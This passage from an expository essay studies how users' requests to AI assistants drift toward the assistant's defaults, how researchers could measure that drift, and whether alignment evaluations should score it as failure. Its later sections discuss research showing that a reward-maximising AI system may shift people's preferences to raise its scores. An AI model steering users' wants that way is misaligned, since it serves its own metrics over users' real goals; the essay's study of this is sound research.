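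Longer chains of edits were also more likely to end in a story with a different pattern of rising and falling fortunes. Deshmukh and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because software is poor at classifying these patterns. Vocabulary is also a limited measure, since a story can have an unusual setting and still have a conventional ending in which the characters learn to forgive.

WildChat users often objected to the answers they got. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 26.5% of WildChat messages were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback on the answer, or more than a third of all messages after the first in each conversation. Some users also resent a refused request unchanged, which is persistence rather than conformity. A new attempt with feedback is as ambiguous as the restated requests that Mysore and colleagues counted.

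Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 94.2% of cases, the earlier version of an edited WildChat prompt was in a different conversation. People tended to open a new chat and paste in the revised prompt, so anyone who studies revisions within conversations will miss most of them. Zhu and colleagues, who used only opening messages, would have counted each revision as a fresh start. A user who pasted in yesterday's story with a new villain would seem to be repeating a phrase out of habit when they were still working on the same story. These revisions can't explain the whole pattern, because they would also make users' tasks look repetitive, and users kept adding new tasks.

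### Why habits might be stable

An assistant's defaults may matter most at the beginning. If people settle into their habits within about five conversations, the answers they get in the first week could affect them more than anything the assistant does in the sixth month. Zhu and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that designers show new users several ways of working with a chatbot before one becomes routine. The changes in phrasing after the move to GPT-4 fit this view, because people would be forming habits again with a new model.

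People who started with the same model remained as different from one another in their phrasing as before. If the model's early answers had shaped how they wrote, their phrasing should have become similar. Small accidents, such as a first prompt that happened to work well, could still have influenced them, but that would be due more to luck than to the model's defaults.

Alternatively, people may have brought their habits with them. WildChat began collecting conversations more than three months after ChatGPT's release, so a person's first conversation in the log may have come after many others with a chatbot. Copilot's new users could have learned on ChatGPT, or carried over the way they typed into search engines, as Liu and colleagues suspected their participants had. The Copilot results support this explanation, since heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations.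 It is the better explanation for phrasing and broad types of use.

We can infer little about the goals behind the requests from either possibility. Suppose the woman with the eulogy opened an account at home after learning at work what to expect from an assistant. Her requests would be conventional throughout the log, and Hicke and Tomlinson's method would show no adaptation because she had done it all before the log began. Even if she asked for more kinds of things over time, such as a toast, a poem and a letter to the council, she could still be leaving out the unusual part of each.

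Li describes how this adaptation can also mislead a company that tests a new model on real users. If people have learned not to ask for what the old model did badly, they may not ask the new one either, and the test will at first miss the improvement. The company would see only that people were asking for the same things as before, and couldn't tell from this whether they had adapted or had never wanted anything else.

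## How to detect drift in a user's requests

A change in a user's requests can have several causes that look the same in the log. For example, in March someone asks an assistant for a birthday toast in the form of a bus timetable, and in September the same account asks for "a short, warm toast". Guests may have disliked the first toast, and the user learned from it. The second toast may be for her boss, which makes it a different task. She may need fewer words to get what she wants because the company updated the model, or her husband may be using the account. She may also have stopped asking for odd toasts because she expects a conventional one whatever she types, which would be anticipatory conformity.

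Finding the cause of a change in requests is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data and more data of the same kind won't decide between them. Hicke and Tomlinson settled one part of the problem by tracing Bing Copilot's trends to newcomers. They compared people who had started at different times and had used the service on only one to four days, which left little time to change. This kind of comparison can't separate learning from conformity, because both are changes within one person that come from experience with the assistant.

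To separate those two, researchers have to start before the user first uses the assistant. They have tried most of the necessary steps, but in different studies. A hypothetical study, in which 800 people use an assistant for their own writing for four weeks, can show how the steps fit together.

### Recording the goal first

Before opening the assistant, half the participants write down what they want from their next piece of writing and how they will judge it. Kim and colleagues use a suitable format in CoTrace, their software for tracing goals through conversations. They write a goal as

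$$g = (o, R), \qquad R = \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}$$

where $o$ is the outcome and each $r$ is a requirement that someone can check separately. For the woman with the eulogy, $o$ is a speech for her father's funeral, and the requirements are that it quotes his letters, mentions the hedge, includes jokes and ends without consolation. The request she sent keeps the outcome and none of the four requirements. A rater can count this without guessing what was on her mind. A broad label such as "write a speech" would have missed the change, because it describes her plan and her request equally well.

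Even a detailed list will be incomplete. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bond and colleagues in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. A requirement that first appears after a draft may therefore be an old one that the user forgot to list. Letting participants add to their lists a day later, before they use the assistant, would catch some of these omissions.

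Earlier experience with chatbots is a harder problem because long-time users may narrow the goal while writing it down. The instructions could ask for a brief like the ones Petridis and colleagues' participants wrote for a human colleague.

The other 400 participants write nothing down, because stating a goal can change what people do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of how asking people about their intentions affects their behaviour. The questions made people slightly more likely to do what they were asked about (d = 0.24, roughly a rise from 50% to 60% of people). The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students. In a commentary with the same title, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that their own review came to a different conclusion,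 and they consider the case for using the effect in public health limited.

Recording a goal first probably makes participants conform less. A woman who has just written "mention the hedge" is more likely to include it in her request. If every participant recorded a goal, even a small effect could lead the study to underestimate how far ordinary users drift.

### Swapping the default

The researchers then do the *default swap*, randomly giving each participant one of two assistants. Both run on the same model, and the researchers keep its version fixed for the four weeks so that updates can't interfere. Hidden instructions make one assistant answer in bullet lists and the other in prose unless the user asks for something else. As in the image experiments by Jahani and colleagues, participants don't know which assistant they have.

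Both assistants must follow explicit requests equally well. If the list assistant kept producing lists after a request for prose, users who stopped asking for prose would be responding to a real limitation. Researchers can check this beforehand by sending both assistants the same explicit requests.

People who work together should also get the same version, since they may share prompts or a screen. For this reason, Wittig and colleagues assigned students to versions of their chatbot by team. But members of a team resemble each other, so 64 students in 25 teams provide less information than 64 students assigned individually.

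Counting requests for lists can mislead. A user whose assistant always writes lists has no need to ask for one, so she could mention lists less often while coming to want them more. Midjourney users similarly wrote "realistic" less often once the images looked realistic by default. The researchers therefore ask everyone, before the swap and every week after it, to write a request to an unfamiliar assistant for a set task, such as summarising a meeting. Because the task is set, a change in people's work also can't directly explain a change in these requests. Participants' own requests are still worth collecting because they show which jobs people bring to the assistant.

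Researchers also have to follow everyone they assigned, including people who lose interest. Wittig and colleagues started with 93 students but excluded 19 from their analysis of conversations for sending fewer than ten prompts. Replies to their monthly survey fell from 47 to 13. Excluding light users makes sense in a study of how conversations unfold, but in a study of drift, the fact that some people stop asking may be the most important result.

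### The effect of the default in an invented example

Suppose that the set task produces these results, which are also invented.

| Assistant | Ask for a list at the start | Ask for a list after four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet lists by default | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Prose by default | 30% | 28% | −2 points |

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

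$$\hat\delta = (55 - 30) - (28 - 30) = 25 - (-2) = 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

A before-and-after study of the list assistant alone would have shown a rise of 25 points, which happens to be close. But it would have shown the same rise whatever happened in the other group. If requests for lists had also risen to 50% among people with the prose assistant, perhaps because a popular article recommended them, the effect of the default would have been only 5 points, and the study would have overstated it fivefold. The same kind of study with the prose assistant alone would have shown a fall of 2 points, and researchers would probably have concluded that people don't adapt.

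The 27 points are the difference between two defaults, so they don't show how much the list assistant drew people towards lists and how much the prose assistant drew them away. A third group, with an assistant that used both formats equally often, would help to separate these effects.

Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the final comparison (55% against 28%) is already a fair estimate. Subtracting the starting values corrects for chance differences between the groups but also adds noise. With 400 people in each group and one request per person each time, the final comparison has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. The margin for the difference-in-differences estimate is about ±9 points if people's first and last requests are uncorrelated. This estimate becomes more precise than the final comparison once that correlation exceeds about 0.5.

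The study measures less precisely whether recording a goal protects people. The estimate comes from comparing the default's effect among the 400 people who recorded goals with its effect among the 400 who didn't. Its margin of error is about ±13 points, so the study could easily miss a moderate protective effect.

### When a company changes the default without randomising

If a company changes a default in one country but not another, researchers can calculate a difference in differences. This depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same average amount if the default had stayed the same. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists a further condition, "no anticipation", which means that the change has no effect before it happens. This condition could easily fail with AI assistants, because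 users who read about an update may start writing differently before they receive it.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that this check isn't decisive, since trends can match beforehand and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

The estimate can also depend on the scale, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains. Suppose that requests for lists rise from 60% to 75% among people who chose a list assistant, and from 20% to 30% among people who chose a prose assistant. The increase is larger for the list users in percentage points (15 against 10) but larger for the prose users in relative terms (50% against 25%). An analyst could therefore report either that the list assistant increased requests for lists or that it held them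 back. Random assignment largely avoids this problem because the groups start at about the same level.

### A later task, blind raters and a choice

The default swap can show that an assistant changed people's requests, but not whether it changed what they wanted, so participants do a writing task without AI after the four weeks. Someone who asks assistants for lists but still writes her own summaries in prose has probably adapted her requests to the tool. If her own summaries have become lists too, the change has spread to her habits or preferences.

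The timing of this task matters because Rahman and colleagues detected a shift in people's values right after a chatbot conversation, but not reliably one task later. The hypothetical study would need at least two measurements, one soon after people last used the assistant and another some weeks later. Each could include an opinion survey, since an attitude shift may not appear in a writing task.

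Raters then compare the finished texts with the goals participants recorded at the start. They mark each requirement as met or missed without knowing which assistant the person used. Bullet points would reveal the assistant, so the researchers have to remove the formatting before raters judge anything else. Two people should rate each text so the researchers can see how often raters agree.

The raters also need to know what the user told the assistant to do and what finally happened, because the two can differ, as they did with the swapped letter in Yang's experiment.

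A rater can tell that the hedge is missing but not whether the woman minds. In the last step, participants see their original and revised goals side by side and choose one. Choosing the revised goal makes it an endorsed change. Each goal should come with a finished text, because participants will choose a polished speech over a list of notes about a hedge, whatever the merits of the notes. Someone therefore has to write the version the participant never requested, and the researchers should present the two texts unlabeled and in random order.

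Some people will choose the revised goal for reasons unrelated to the default, just as many of Yang's participants changed their stated intent even when the assistant had done what they asked. The researchers therefore have to compare how often people in each group reject their original goal. Asking people how confident they feel would be a poor substitute. Yang found no detectable difference in confidence across the six conditions (averages ranged from 69 to 76 out of 100), even though most people in one condition had sent a letter that contradicted their instruction.

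### What other designs can detect

Few researchers will be able to recruit 800 participants, but simpler designs can answer part of the question. The table compares these designs with a default swap without recorded goals or later tasks.

| Design | Wording adaptation | Request narrowing | Goal revision | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Yes, including its effect on the result | No, because it starts from the prompt that the user sent | No | No |
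| Shuffled baseline | Shows that phrasing changes over time, but not why | No | No, because a new goal looks like a new task | No |
| Stated-intention coding | Partly, if raters compare the prompt with the goal | Yes, if the user listed requirements beforehand | Yes, if the user states the goal again later | No |
| Interviews | Yes, if users noticed it | Yes, if users remember it | Partly, because memories may change with the goal | Weakly, without an earlier measurement |
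| Delayed measurement | Shows whether a habit lasts | Only if users choose what to ask for | Yes, with a goal recorded earlier | Yes, with an earlier measurement and a comparison group |
| Default swap alone | Yes, as an average effect | Only as content missing from one group's requests | Can't separate it from other changes in requests | Only with a separate survey |

Replay tests work for text as well as images. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote a single message from a participant, kept the earlier conversation and the state of the task fixed, and compared the assistant's next response with the original. The responses shifted in the direction the researchers had predicted. They repeated the test with four assistant models from three companies and found the same relationships. This method isolates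 the effect of a change in wording, but it can't show why a user would make that change, because the researchers made it themselves.

A shuffled baseline like the one Zhu and colleagues used can show that a user's messages grow more alike over time. But the trend will look the same whether the user has settled into one long project or given up on other projects.

Interviews are valuable because interviewers can ask directly about requests that people gave up, but people's memories of their conversations may be quite unreliable. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations with an AI, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. Some may have deferred to the software, but they would have had less reason to if they had been sure of their memories.

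### Unsent requests

Comparing recorded goals with actual requests helps researchers find requests that participants never sent. If a participant lists a funeral speech with jokes as a goal but asks the assistant only for an order of service, she may have narrowed her request, or she may have wanted to write the speech herself. Researchers still have to ask her which it was.

People also type requests and delete them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged keyboard and mouse input while people used a chatbot. The software stored consecutive keypresses as text and counted consecutive deletions. An analyst could often work out from such a log that someone typed "with jokes about the hedge", deleted it and sent the rest.

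Recording deleted text would miss anything that the person dismissed before typing. Deletions are also ambiguous, since people remove words that are misspelt or repeated. The recording is intrusive too. The participants in that study had consented to it, but a company that quietly stored its customers' deleted sentences would be collecting what they had decided not to share.

### Labels and distances

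Reading thousands of requests is slow, so researchers often have a language model label them. The results can be unreliable, as with Hicke and Tomlinson's labels for completed tasks, where even two people agreed on only 62% of a sample. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two people was 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the sample by chance. The language model agreed with one of them on 52% of conversations (κ = 0.29) and with the other on 39% (κ = 0.12).

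Rare labels were more common in the sample than in ordinary use. After correcting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the model would agree with one of the two people on 72% of conversations and with the other on 81%. But when they checked WildChat conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, many contained no real task, only a message such as "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the task was. A user who switched from chatting to issuing commands could seem to be getting better results even if the answers had not improved.

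Labelling errors can also hide drift. If software mislabelled 20% of the requests in the invented study, equally often in both directions and in both groups, the measured effect of the default would shrink from 27 points to about 16. Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can make an effect appear where none exists. This could happen if the software receives the assistant's reply along with the request, and labels the request as asking for a list because the reply contains one. The software should therefore receive only the request.

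Smaller questions may be easier to label. When people checked CoTrace's output on sampled conversations, they found it over 90% accurate at extracting goals and requirements and at tracing who had influenced each one. The two checks aren't directly comparable, but it is surely easier to judge whether a request mentions a hedge than whether a conversation succeeded.

Other researchers measure the distance between texts instead of labelling them. Software first turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhu and colleagues used the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 for identical texts, and counted a new type of phrasing when a text was at least 0.125 away from all the user's earlier types. Their conclusions held for thresholds from 0.075 to 0.175.

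However, embeddings reflect both style and meaning. "Write a eulogy about my father and his hedge" and "Write a eulogy about my father and his garden" may be very close, although the second drops the woman's plan. A curt version of the first that keeps the hedge could be further away. Researchers can test this by writing some pairs that differ only in style and others that differ only in one requirement, then checking which pairs are further apart.

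Separating the phrasing of a request from its task, as Zhu and colleagues did, reduces the problem. But they count demands such as "simple words only" as part of the task, so they would presumably treat a growing habit of asking for bullet points as a change of task too. Their finding that phrasing settles early therefore doesn't rule out drift towards an assistant's usual format.

### Simulated users

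Companies often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models instructed to act as customers. Simulations are cheap and easy to repeat, but a simulated user can't lose sight of a private goal, because its goal is written in its instructions. If it narrows a request, the cause may be those instructions or its training, and neither explains what a person would do.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change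 course quietly, whereas people pushed back. In a log, this behavior would look like more conformity than real customers show.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that several studies have found similar faults in simulators built from ordinary chat models, and that these findings have led researchers to train simulators on human data. Such training doesn't guarantee a better result. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models that their developers had tuned to simulate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67.

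User simulators are more useful for testing the analysis. A researcher could instruct a fifth of them to drop one requirement before sending each request, then check whether the labelling software and the statistics identify that fifth. If the analysis misses this planted drift, it is unlikely to detect drift in real users.

### Software that tracks goals

Tools for tracking goals could make some of these measurements routine. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that uses a language model to infer a user's goals from each message, merge them with earlier ones and judge whether each answer addresses them. The interface shows the results beside the conversation. In a study with 20 people, those using OnGoal spent less time and effort reaching their goals in a writing task than those using an ordinary chat interface, and they tried new ways of prompting. This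 complicates measurement, because the tool changes the behavior the researcher is trying to observe. In the invented study, either both groups or neither would need to have it.

Merging requirements can also remove evidence of drift. If "include jokes" and "keep it dignified" become "use gentle humour", the current list no longer shows what the user first wanted. CoTrace keeps a history of when each requirement appeared, changed or disappeared, and who was responsible. But CoTrace analyses finished conversations and OnGoal analyses messages, so neither can recover a requirement that the user dropped before writing their first message.

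Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose a record of goals that persists across conversations. It would link each request to the larger aim it serves, keep a history of changes, mark goals as active, completed or abandoned, and distinguish what the user wrote from what the system inferred. This last distinction is essential for detecting drift. Without it, an assistant could infer from a standard request that the woman wanted a standard eulogy, store this as her goal and later report that she had achieved it.

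The proposed software is a design that has not yet been tested. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely have a reliable record of people's true goals to test it against. Even people's own reports are imperfect when their aims are incomplete or still developing. They suggest that the software offer its inferences as candidates for the user to correct. These corrections would improve the record, but users may also adopt a well-phrased candidate as their goal, as they can with a first draft.

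They also warn that employers could use such a record to monitor staff. An employee who knows a manager can read the record may leave out more unusual goals, which is the kind of anticipatory conformity Zuboff originally described.

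## Whether alignment evaluations should count it as a failure

A developer who detects drift in users' requests still has to decide whether the assistant did anything wrong. *Alignment evaluations* test whether an AI system behaves as its users, developers or the wider public want. The woman with the eulogy got a good version of what she asked for, so her assistant would pass most current evaluations.

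### What evaluations score now

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tests. Some rely on users' votes, as Chatbot Arena does, and some on a language model's verdicts, which can depend on the order and length of the answers. Others check answers against fixed criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, or compare a model's opinions with those of survey respondents. Researchers who study programming assistants log which suggestions people accept, and those who study design tools ask people how well the result fits their intention. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* that benchmarks for longer conversations mostly record whether the model completed a well-defined task.

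Of these measures, the rating of fit with the user's intention is most likely to register the missing hedge, but only if the woman answers with her original plan in mind.

Hegemann and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for measuring whether users think an AI system acts in line with their values, so they built one. They collected 1,429 items from earlier research, narrowed them down with experts, and had 607 people use the remaining items to rate AI scenarios. The final 13 items measure whether users think the system understands what matters to them and acts accordingly.

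The woman might score the assistant differently on these two parts. If she still wants the speech about the hedge, she may give it a low score for understanding, or she may excuse it because she never mentioned the hedge. If she has come to want a conventional eulogy, she will probably give it high scores for both. The assistant could therefore score higher on alignment in the case where her wishes changed more.

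Researchers often treat what people choose as a record of what they value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values. The 82% figure is partly a result of how they found the papers, because they started from four influential works on training AI with human feedback, which usually takes the form of choices between answers, and searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They also found that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but this is weak evidence because their raters agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

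Preferences between answers are a poor guide to anticipatory conformity because the user scales back the request before seeing any answer. The woman's eulogy matches her request but meets none of the four requirements in her stated goal.

Conformity can even raise a company's scores. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users want something ordinary and are satisfied 95% of the time, while the other 40 want something unusual and are satisfied 30% of the time. Average satisfaction is

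$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 69\%$$

If those 40 learn to ask for ordinary things and judge the answers by what they asked for, satisfaction rises to 95% without any change in the model. This is the reverse of Li's example, in which a better model attracted harder requests and so completed fewer of them.

### Answering too early

In what Jo and colleagues call a *Fantasia interaction*, an AI system commits to one interpretation of a prompt that may be only an early sign of what the user wants. The name comes from the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. Jo and colleagues attribute the problem both to users, who type something quickly because working out what they want takes effort, and to developers, who train models to answer the prompt as written.

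They describe three kinds of failure. In *premature execution*, the system carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want. For example, a course applicant asks for a draft personal statement before deciding what story to tell, then spends longer repairing the draft than planning would have taken. In *false satisfaction*, the result is good in the short term but works against the user's longer-term goals, as when someone with burnout asks for productivity advice, gets some useful tips and carries on. In *anchoring*, the first output limits the ideas the user considers afterwards.

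False satisfaction describes the eulogy case best, if the woman is pleased with the text on Tuesday but regrets it on Thursday. Premature execution fits less well, because she had a complete plan before she typed anything and the assistant couldn't have known about it. Jo and colleagues focus mainly on users who have not yet formed a goal. Their evidence is earlier research and some example conversations, which make the failures plausible but don't show how common they are.

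They also suggest two measures, but neither reliably detects conformity. *Revision burden* counts edits and restarts, so a user who accepts a standard text unchanged gets a perfect score. *Path dependence* measures how closely the final text resembles the model's first suggestion. It would be as high for someone whose first draft was exactly right as for the woman.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers have long known that satisfied people may have lowered their expectations. In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Jon Elster asks why a society should judge itself by how well it satisfies people's wants, if people adjust their wants to what they can get. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster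 calls wants of this kind *adaptive preferences*.

Ingrid Robeyns compares several versions of the idea in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. For Elster, the adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who are hungry and ill but report being happy because they have learned to have "realistic" desires. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes preferences deformed by ignorance or unreflective habit as well as by injustice. The philosopher Serene Khader limits the term to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person formed in bad conditions but probably wouldn't have formed in better ones.

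A woman who asks for something else but still wants the speech about the hedge does not have an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because what she wants hasn't changed. If a year of standard texts led her to think that jokes about hedges were silly anyway, her preference would be closer to what Elster describes. Khader's definition would exclude even this case, because her basic flourishing doesn't depend on such jokes.

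The comparison with poverty therefore exaggerates the usual stakes, but the objection to using satisfaction as the measure still holds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which considers an economy with human-level AI, warns that an AI system could pursue a person's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that assistants that learn only from what people choose may serve their short-term wishes at the expense of their long-term well-being, particularly when companies profit from quick gratification.

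### Scoring by earlier or later preferences

If current satisfaction isn't enough, evaluators need to decide which preferences to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this choice mathematically. In standard theory, an AI system maximises the total of a fixed reward. They let the reward depend on $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the system's actions can change. If $R_\theta(t)$ is the value of what happens at step $t$ to a person in state $\theta$, an evaluator can add up the rewards over $H$ steps in at least three ways:

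$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

The first uses the person's preferences at the start, the second uses their preferences at each moment, and the third uses their preferences at the end.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A user initially values a personal letter at 8 and a standard one at 5. Assistant A writes only standard letters, and after the first five the user values them at 9. Assistant B writes only personal letters, which the user still values at 8. The table gives the totals for 10 letters and for 40.

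| Preferences used | A, 10 letters | B, 10 letters | A, 40 letters | B, 40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50 | 80 | 200 | 320 |
| Real-time | 70 | 80 | 340 | 320 |
| Final | 90 | 80 | 360 | 320 |

Initial preferences favour B and final preferences favour A, however many letters there are. With real-time preferences, the result depends on the number of letters. If the user's preferences take $n$ letters to change, A's total over $H$ letters is $9H - 4n$ and B's is $8H$, so A is ahead once $H$ is greater than $4n$, which here means after 20 letters. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of cases, that a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will change someone's preferences if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

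They liken standard training on human ratings to the final version, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. This would make standard training closest to the version that always favours A.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of choosing the preferences and find problems with all of them. Using initial preferences can hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. The most cautious option allows only behaviour that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no AI. Suppose every version of the letter writer values their unaided letters at 7. Assistant A fails because the original user values its letters at 5. Assistant B passes as long as the user who got used to standard letters would still value personal ones at 7 or more. If that user finds personal letters embarrassing and values them at 4, both assistants fail, and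 the user has to write their own letters.

The scores also don't show why the user's opinion changed. Recipients may have said that the personal letters were hard to follow, or the user may have given up on getting good ones. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe a welcome influence if the story behind it is different.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose that developers limit how they do so. They argue that a system should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and shouldn't add to factual errors that shape their preferences. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. They also require that people endorse the result in retrospect and that the system's influence stay within bounds.

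Assistant A can meet one of these last two requirements and fail the other. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences, so A passes with a user who now values standard letters at 9. They judge influence by comparing the person's preferences with what those preferences would have been under some baseline. If the baseline is no change, A has shifted the value the user places on a standard letter by 4 points and fails any limit below 4.

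Kanwal and Tran leave the limit and the baseline open, but suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For letters, it might be a good secretary, though a good secretary could also have talked the user out of the personal ones.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an assistant by standards appropriate to its social role instead of by anyone's preferences. A speechwriter given the description "a retired bus driver who loved his garden" would ask what he was like, and failing to ask would be a professional lapse even if the client was happy with the speech. This approach avoids choosing between earlier and later preferences, but people would still have to agree on what the role requires, and the comparison is imperfect because speechwriters are paid for the time they spend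 asking questions.

### Reasons not to count it

One objection is that users may have no original preference to protect. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while choosing, and that making a choice changes weak preferences most. For example, a user who asks for a birthday toast without any idea of what it should say has no original plan to give up.

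People also change their answers when no assistant is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in each of three to five sessions. Among the 404 people in the analysis, answers to the same question varied about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Without a comparison group, a study that compared users' goals before and after a month with an assistant could mistake some of this variation for drift.

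Researchers could also ask people for their goals on two occasions before they use the assistant, and count only the requirements people give both times. The woman would surely mention the hedge both times, since her father spent nineteen years on it.

A second objection is that learning to use any tool includes learning what not to ask of it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many are fully rational and that the person's own appraisal shows which ones are. On this view, someone who gives up on ornate letters and is glad to have done so has no complaint against the assistant.

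But the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would also approve of that opinion, at least until someone gave him a grape. An evaluator who relies on users' approval therefore has to offer them what they gave up asking for.

Protecting people's first preferences can also hold them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, updates it at a rate $\lambda$, and pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$. Users also learn from their surroundings at a rate $w$, while the values that suit those surroundings drift at a speed $v$. Without random changes or social influence, their equations imply that users settle at a distance behind the changing world of

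$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, users lag six times as far behind as they would without an assistant. A stronger pull increases the lag, and faster updating reduces it.

The model is a thought experiment rather than evidence about real users. It assumes that some set of values suits each environment best, and that assistants pull people towards their past values. Still, if evaluators penalised every departure from a user's first goal, developers would have a reason to build assistants that pull people back in this way.

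Evaluators might also see a problem where the user sees none. Robeyns describes Khader's warnings to people who look for adaptive preferences in others, and two of them apply here. Such people can mistake a practical constraint for a psychological one, and they can misread a sensible trade-off. The woman had until Thursday, and an evaluator who concluded that she had lowered her aspirations might have overlooked that deadline.

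Developers could respond to a penalty by making assistants ask more questions. Suppose that one request in 20 conceals a fuller goal, that a question takes ten seconds to answer, and that half the people with a concealed goal mention it when asked. The assistant would have to ask 40 questions on average to recover one goal, which would take users nearly seven minutes in total. Recovering a goal is worth that much time when the requests are for eulogies, but not when they are for shopping lists.

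Jo and colleagues propose that the system weigh the burden of interrupting the user and decide each time whether to ask for information, offer other kinds of help, help the user work out a goal, or simply answer. For the eulogy, the system could write the standard version and add one line offering to build the speech around something her father wrote or did.

The last objection, a practical one, is that a single-conversation test starts with the lowered request, so it can't show what the user would have asked for with a different assistant. Jo and colleagues recognise this as a central difficulty, since no one can have the same conversation twice. A default swap can still show the average effect of a default, though it takes weeks and real participants.

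### A test with three conditions

These arguments suggest a middle position, which is a synthesis and not a published proposal. Drift would count as a failure only if it met three conditions:

1. It follows from a default that researchers assigned at random.
2. The user does not endorse it after seeing the original goal and the revised one side by side.
3. The assistant could have served the original goal at a similar cost.

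Randomisation separates the effect of the default from ordinary changes of mind. The second condition excludes cases where users have learned something or are happy with a simpler plan. The third excludes real limits of the technology, such as the image model's inability to draw paws. "Cost" has to include the user's effort as well as computing, because some people have to adapt much more than others to get the same result.

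Researchers can check the second and third conditions for each person, but random assignment shows only the average effect of a default. They can therefore estimate a rate for a group but can't establish that an assistant failed a particular person. Let $L_A$ be the share of people with default A who dropped a recorded requirement, still prefer the original goal, and could have achieved it with the assistant with similar effort. Let $L_B$ be the same share for default B. The difference $L_A - L_B$ estimates how much more of this loss default A causes than default B.

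Suppose each group has 400 people. With default A, 120 people drop a requirement, 70 of them prefer their original goal, and the assistant could have served 50 of those 70, so $L_A$ is 12.5%. With default B, 80 people drop a requirement, 40 of them prefer their original goal, and the assistant could have served 30 of those 40, so $L_B$ is 7.5%. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. A simple count of dropped requirements would show a difference of 10 points because it includes changes that people welcomed and goals that the assistant couldn't have served.

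The test can miss conformity in two ways. If both assistants write smooth eulogies by default, people may leave out their hedges equally often with each, and the test will show no difference. One assistant should therefore invite unusual requests or offer alternatives. People who learned to expect conventional text before the study, as the woman did at work, may also send the same scaled-back request to either assistant.

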